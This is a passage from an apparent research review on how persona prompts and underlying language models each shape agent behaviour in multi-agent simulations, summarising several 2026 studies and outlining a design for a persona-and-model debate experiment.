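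In some published studies, persona and model account for very unequal shares of the variance, partly because of which personas were chosen. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote about a workday as someone with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and model judges rated the symptoms in each text. Persona accounted for 89.5 percent of the variance in the ratings and model for 2.6 percent. Persona was likely to have a large share because the personas differed in exactly the symptoms that the judges rated. Models can still differ widely on one persona when the model's overall share is small. The moderate persona averaged 10.0 points out of 36 on Claude and 18.6 on GPT-5.1. The equation used to calculate these shares has no interaction term, so any interaction between persona and model counts as noise.

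### A social network with rotated models

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate the two effects among interacting agents. It reports 214 simulations of a social network, using 43 personas taken from real Moltbook agents. Each persona consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five of the agent's earlier posts. The simulations used five open models of moderate size: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Magistral Small, GLM-4-32B and Gemma 4 31B.

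Roytburg and Ippolito divided the personas into groups, ran each group on one model, and then repeated the simulation with the models rotated among the groups. This let them compare the same persona on different models. Each simulation contained ten agents per model, and there were 100 simulations with two models, 90 with three and 24 with four. On average, a persona received 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss and 8.9 when it ran on Magistral.

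Each simulation lasted 100 steps. At each step, about 30 percent of the agents saw a feed of posts and could write a post or a comment. Two rules stopped any model's agents from getting more attention merely by posting first or most. Every agent published one post before the first step, and the software temporarily barred a model's agents from posting when their share of all posts rose more than 5 percentage points above an equal share.

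The main outcome was the number of comments per post that an agent received from others. The table gives the percentage of the variance in this outcome that each factor explains by itself. The factors overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

| Factor | Two models | Three models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 8.6 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Agent's own model | 10.2 | 15.6 | 31.7 |
| Own model and partners' models | 27.8 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
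| Run | 35.0 | 21.9 | 4.9 |
| Persona, on held-out data | 6.8 | 2.5 | −7.0 |
| Agent's own model, on held-out data | 6.7 | 14.9 | 31.6 |

In the two-model simulations, knowing which models an agent's partners ran on raised the explained share from 10.2 to 27.8 percent. This information adds nothing in the last column because the same four models took part every time.

For the held-out figures, Roytburg and Ippolito removed overall differences between runs, fitted the statistical model to four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. Testing on held-out data matters because a formula with 43 personas has far more chances to fit accidental patterns than one with five models. A negative figure means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The test strengthens the case that the language model mattered more than the persona in simulations with three or four models. With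 two models, persona and model have equal figures, so the model doesn't outweigh the persona in mixtures of every size.

### Why the model's share rose

Roytburg and Ippolito suggest that model effects may come to dominate as networks become more mixed, but the simulations varied which models were included as well as how many. Agents running on gpt-oss attracted the most comments, and gpt-oss was in all of the four-model simulations but missing from many of the two-model ones. Whether an agent ran on gpt-oss explained, by itself, 0.8 percent of the variance with two models and 28.8 percent with four. Most of the 31.7 percent therefore reflects the popularity of gpt-oss.

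Leaving out one model at a time shows how much the results depend on which models are included. When Roytburg and Ippolito dropped every two-model simulation that included GLM-4, the model's share fell from 10.2 to 2.3 percent and the persona's rose to 13.3 percent. The persona's share was also larger than the model's when they dropped the simulations with Qwen instead. When they dropped those with Magistral, the model's share rose to 25.2 percent, compared with 9.2 percent for the persona.

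The popularity of gpt-oss seems robust. It led in 58 of 63 four-model simulations when Roytburg and Ippolito added other combinations of models. Magistral's unpopularity depended more on which other models were included. It came last in 23 of the 24 simulations without Gemma, but Gemma usually came last when it was included.

Another measure of popularity also rose with the number of models, partly for arithmetical reasons. Roytburg and Ippolito divided a model's share of the comments by the share expected if agents chose posts at random, and subtracted 1. For gpt-oss, this score averaged +0.48 with three models and +0.93 with four. But the score would rise as models were added even if a gpt-oss post were always three times as attractive as any other. In an even mix of two models, gpt-oss would get 75 percent of the comments, which scores +0.5. In an even mix of four, it would get 50 percent,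 which scores +1. This effect can't explain the whole rise, because a fixed advantage that scores +0.48 with three models would score only about +0.57 with four.

### What a count of comments measures

The number of comments a post attracts doesn't measure how well it argues. A post with an obvious mistake may get more replies than a sound one, and the replies may be praise, corrections or changes of subject. The count also depends on the tastes of the agents who reply. Laustsen and colleagues similarly found that persuasion depended more on the listener than on the speaker.

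How comments are counted can reverse the result. With two models, counting total comments made persona look more important than model, because some personas posted more than others and so had more posts that could receive comments. Dividing by the number of posts removes this advantage. That makes sense for studying how attractive a single post is, but talking a lot can be part of a persona, so the total may be the better measure for studying who dominates a debate.

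Long posts attracted more comments, and gpt-oss wrote long ones. Adjusting for length cut its lead over the average agent in four-model simulations from 0.90 to 0.46 standard deviations, so about half of its advantage was associated with length.

The network's rules also affected the results. In a test with three models, Roytburg and Ippolito removed the posting limit. GLM-4's agents then flooded the network with posts, and gpt-oss went from 27 percent more comments than chance would predict to 52 percent fewer. In another test, they gave every agent the same ranked feed without random variation, and Qwen's preference for gpt-oss disappeared. They ran these checks from a single random starting point, but the results suggest that a model's popularity in one debate won't necessarily carry over to another.

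Finally, Roytburg and Ippolito predicted comments per post from post length, writing style, model and persona together. These four factors explained 25.9 percent of the variance on held-out data. Leaving out the model lowered this by 0.1 percentage points, and leaving out the persona lowered it by 0.8. The model and persona both help determine what an agent writes, but these small drops mean that they affect popularity almost entirely through the text, as one would expect when readers never see the name of the model.

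### What the text reveals

Roytburg and Ippolito also trained a program to recognise authors from the words and letter patterns in a single post or comment. It identified the model, out of five, 92 percent of the time and the persona, out of 43, 32.6 percent of the time. Random guessing would get the model right about 20 percent of the time and the persona 2.3 percent, so the program's accuracy was less than 5 times chance for models and 14 times chance for personas.

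A longer sample of text narrows the gap. The table shows how often programs recognised the model and the persona from all of an agent's posts in one simulation.

| What the program compared | Model recognised | Persona recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 80% | 73% |
| Meaning | 79% | 83% |
| Style | 76% | 22% |

An agent's writing style mainly reflects its model, while its choice of subject mainly reflects its persona. The earlier finding that agents on GLM-4.5-Air kept returning to freedom of expression fits this pattern only partly, because their choice of subject reflected the model.

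Rotating the models makes these results more informative than Dietrich's, where only one model played the balanced role. Roytburg and Ippolito's program identified the model 90 percent of the time even on personas that weren't in its training data, so it wasn't just learning which characters ran on which model. Some models expressed their personas more recognisably than others. Within a single model's posts and comments, a program identified the persona 50.8 percent of the time for Gemma and 22.3 percent for Qwen. This looks like an interaction between model and persona, which the variance shares for comments leave out.

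### Persuasion across personas and models

In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent changes its position, which is closer to the concerns of a debate than the reaction measured by comments. They tested each of six personas on each of three models. Five of the personas were named after well-known model families, and each described a manner in one sentence. For example, the "Claude" persona is thoughtful and articulate, whichever model plays it.

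Each agent first chose between two opposing claims, such as that social media platforms should or should not be liable for harmful posts. In most conditions, it then read a one-sentence argument for the other side that used one of five tactics, such as an appeal to authority or evidence. The agent also had to say whether it agreed, restate the new position and name a consideration it would apply in future. The experimenters asked for its position again straight away, and once more after eight unrelated questions. They counted an agent as persuaded if it had switched sides and still held the new position at the end.

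The table gives the percentage persuaded, averaged here over the five tactics and a baseline without any tactic.

| Persona | gpt-4.1-nano | mistral-nemo-12b | llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65 | 29 | 78 |
| "Claude" | 64 | 43 | 57 |
| "GPT" | 67 | 43 | 79 |
| "LLaMA" | 67 | 43 | 79 |
| "Mistral" | 64 | 42 | 84 |
| "Qwen" | 60 | 43 | 75 |

The model accounts for about 85 percent of the variance among these 18 averages and the persona for less than 5. The remaining 10 percent is interaction and noise. Some of it is probably real interaction, because the neutral persona was 15 points harder to persuade than the "Claude" persona on the Mistral model and 21 points easier on the Llama model. Experiments on each model alone would have led to clear but opposite conclusions about which of these personas is more open-minded.

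These shares are almost the reverse of those for the ADHD personas. Descriptions such as "polite, structured, and efficient" have little to do with whether an agent should change its mind about social media, whereas the ADHD personas described the behaviour that the judges rated. Neither split holds for personas and models in general.

The percentages also measure more than a response to arguments. In the baseline, agents running on Llama changed their positions and kept the new ones 86.7 percent of the time, and each of the five tactics lowered that figure. Many of these agents evidently had no firm position or went along with where the conversation seemed to be heading.

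Jeong and colleagues then gave persuaded and unpersuaded agents an unrelated task. Agents spent 56 percent longer on web research after a persuasive exchange than after a neutral one. But the combinations of persona and tactic that produced the most persuasion didn't reliably produce the largest changes in behaviour. Researchers who find that persona affects agents' stated positions therefore can't assume a matching effect on what agents do.

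### A design for a debate study

In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) used a design close to the one a debate study would need. They simulated a spine surgery department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases and the chair made the decision. They generated the reports on each case once and reused them word for word, so the reports couldn't differ between personas. The chair chose to operate immediately in 57 percent of runs without a persona, 93 percent with an autocratic persona and 2 percent with an avoidant one.

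On a subset of ten cases, switching the model behind the chair and its deputy changed these figures by only 3 to 20 points. But the personas were strong, since Bai and colleagues told the autocratic chair to rule quickly and changed the deputy's instructions along with the chair's. When they described only the chair's character, without rules of conduct, the autocratic persona kept 57 percent of its effect and the avoidant persona kept 76 percent. Without this comparison, a study would mix up the effect of a personality with the effect of an order.

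A debate study could combine each of four persona settings (a sceptic, a mediator, an advocate and no persona) with each of three models, which gives 12 kinds of agent. Without the no-persona setting, a difference between the sceptic and the mediator wouldn't show which of them departed from the model's usual behaviour. Each persona should also have at least two wordings, so that the results don't depend on a particular phrasing.

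Every kind of agent should then face a range of partners. With 12 kinds of agent, there are 144 pairings if the order of speaking counts. Running each pairing in both orders also balances the advantage of speaking early that Xu and colleagues found. Ten topics and five repetitions would make 7,200 debates. If that is too many, each agent could face four opponents instead of twelve, chosen so that every persona and model appears equally often, which would reduce the total to 2,400. Before letting agents debate freely, the experimenter could also show them all the same prewritten objection, so that any difference in their first replies would have to come from the agents and not from their partners.

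Debate topics need to vary because they can affect agents' behaviour more than personas do. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten personas on three models in games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona did in how often agents read, talked or ran tests. Personas still made a large difference within a story, but a persona's habits in one story rarely carried over to another, so a sceptic who makes many rebuttals about tax may make few about medicine.

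Repetitions show how much of a difference is noise, but high agreement between them does not by itself show that a persona makes a model more reliable. In Bai and colleagues' study, all three runs of a case agreed in 50 percent of cases without a persona, and in 85 to 90 percent with an autocratic or avoidant chair. But a chair that ignored the patient and chose surgery at random with 93 percent probability would make the same choice in all three runs in about 80 percent of cases (0.93³). After a correction for chance, agreement was no higher with these personas than without one.

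More repetitions can't make up for using a single model or scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates errors that shrink with more questions, wordings and repetitions from those that shrink only when researchers combine several models or scoring methods. Debates therefore need several judges, preferably running on models that don't take part. The text itself can reveal which model wrote it, even when the agents' names are hidden. People should also check a sample of the ratings, as five psychologists did for the ADHD study. Their average ratings of 20 texts agreed closely with those of the three model judges (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement), although all three judges were also among the seven models being tested.

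The judges should count rebuttals, concessions and accurate uses of evidence separately, because a persona might change one without affecting the others. Agents should also answer the questions without a debate. When Xu and colleagues tested their personality instructions this way, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 52.0 and 53.5 percent with them and 52.6 percent without. The instructions therefore probably didn't affect debates by making that model better or worse at the questions. Researchers should also check for empty answers, which a full context window can cause.

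Motger and colleagues found that many papers only partly describe their personas and model assignments, so a study should publish both in full. It should report each persona's effect on each model in plain units, such as rebuttals per debate, before it reports any shares of variance. In case 3, the sceptic persona adds 4 rebuttals on model A and none on model B. Those figures are more useful to someone choosing an agent than the finding that persona, model and interaction each account for a third of the variance.
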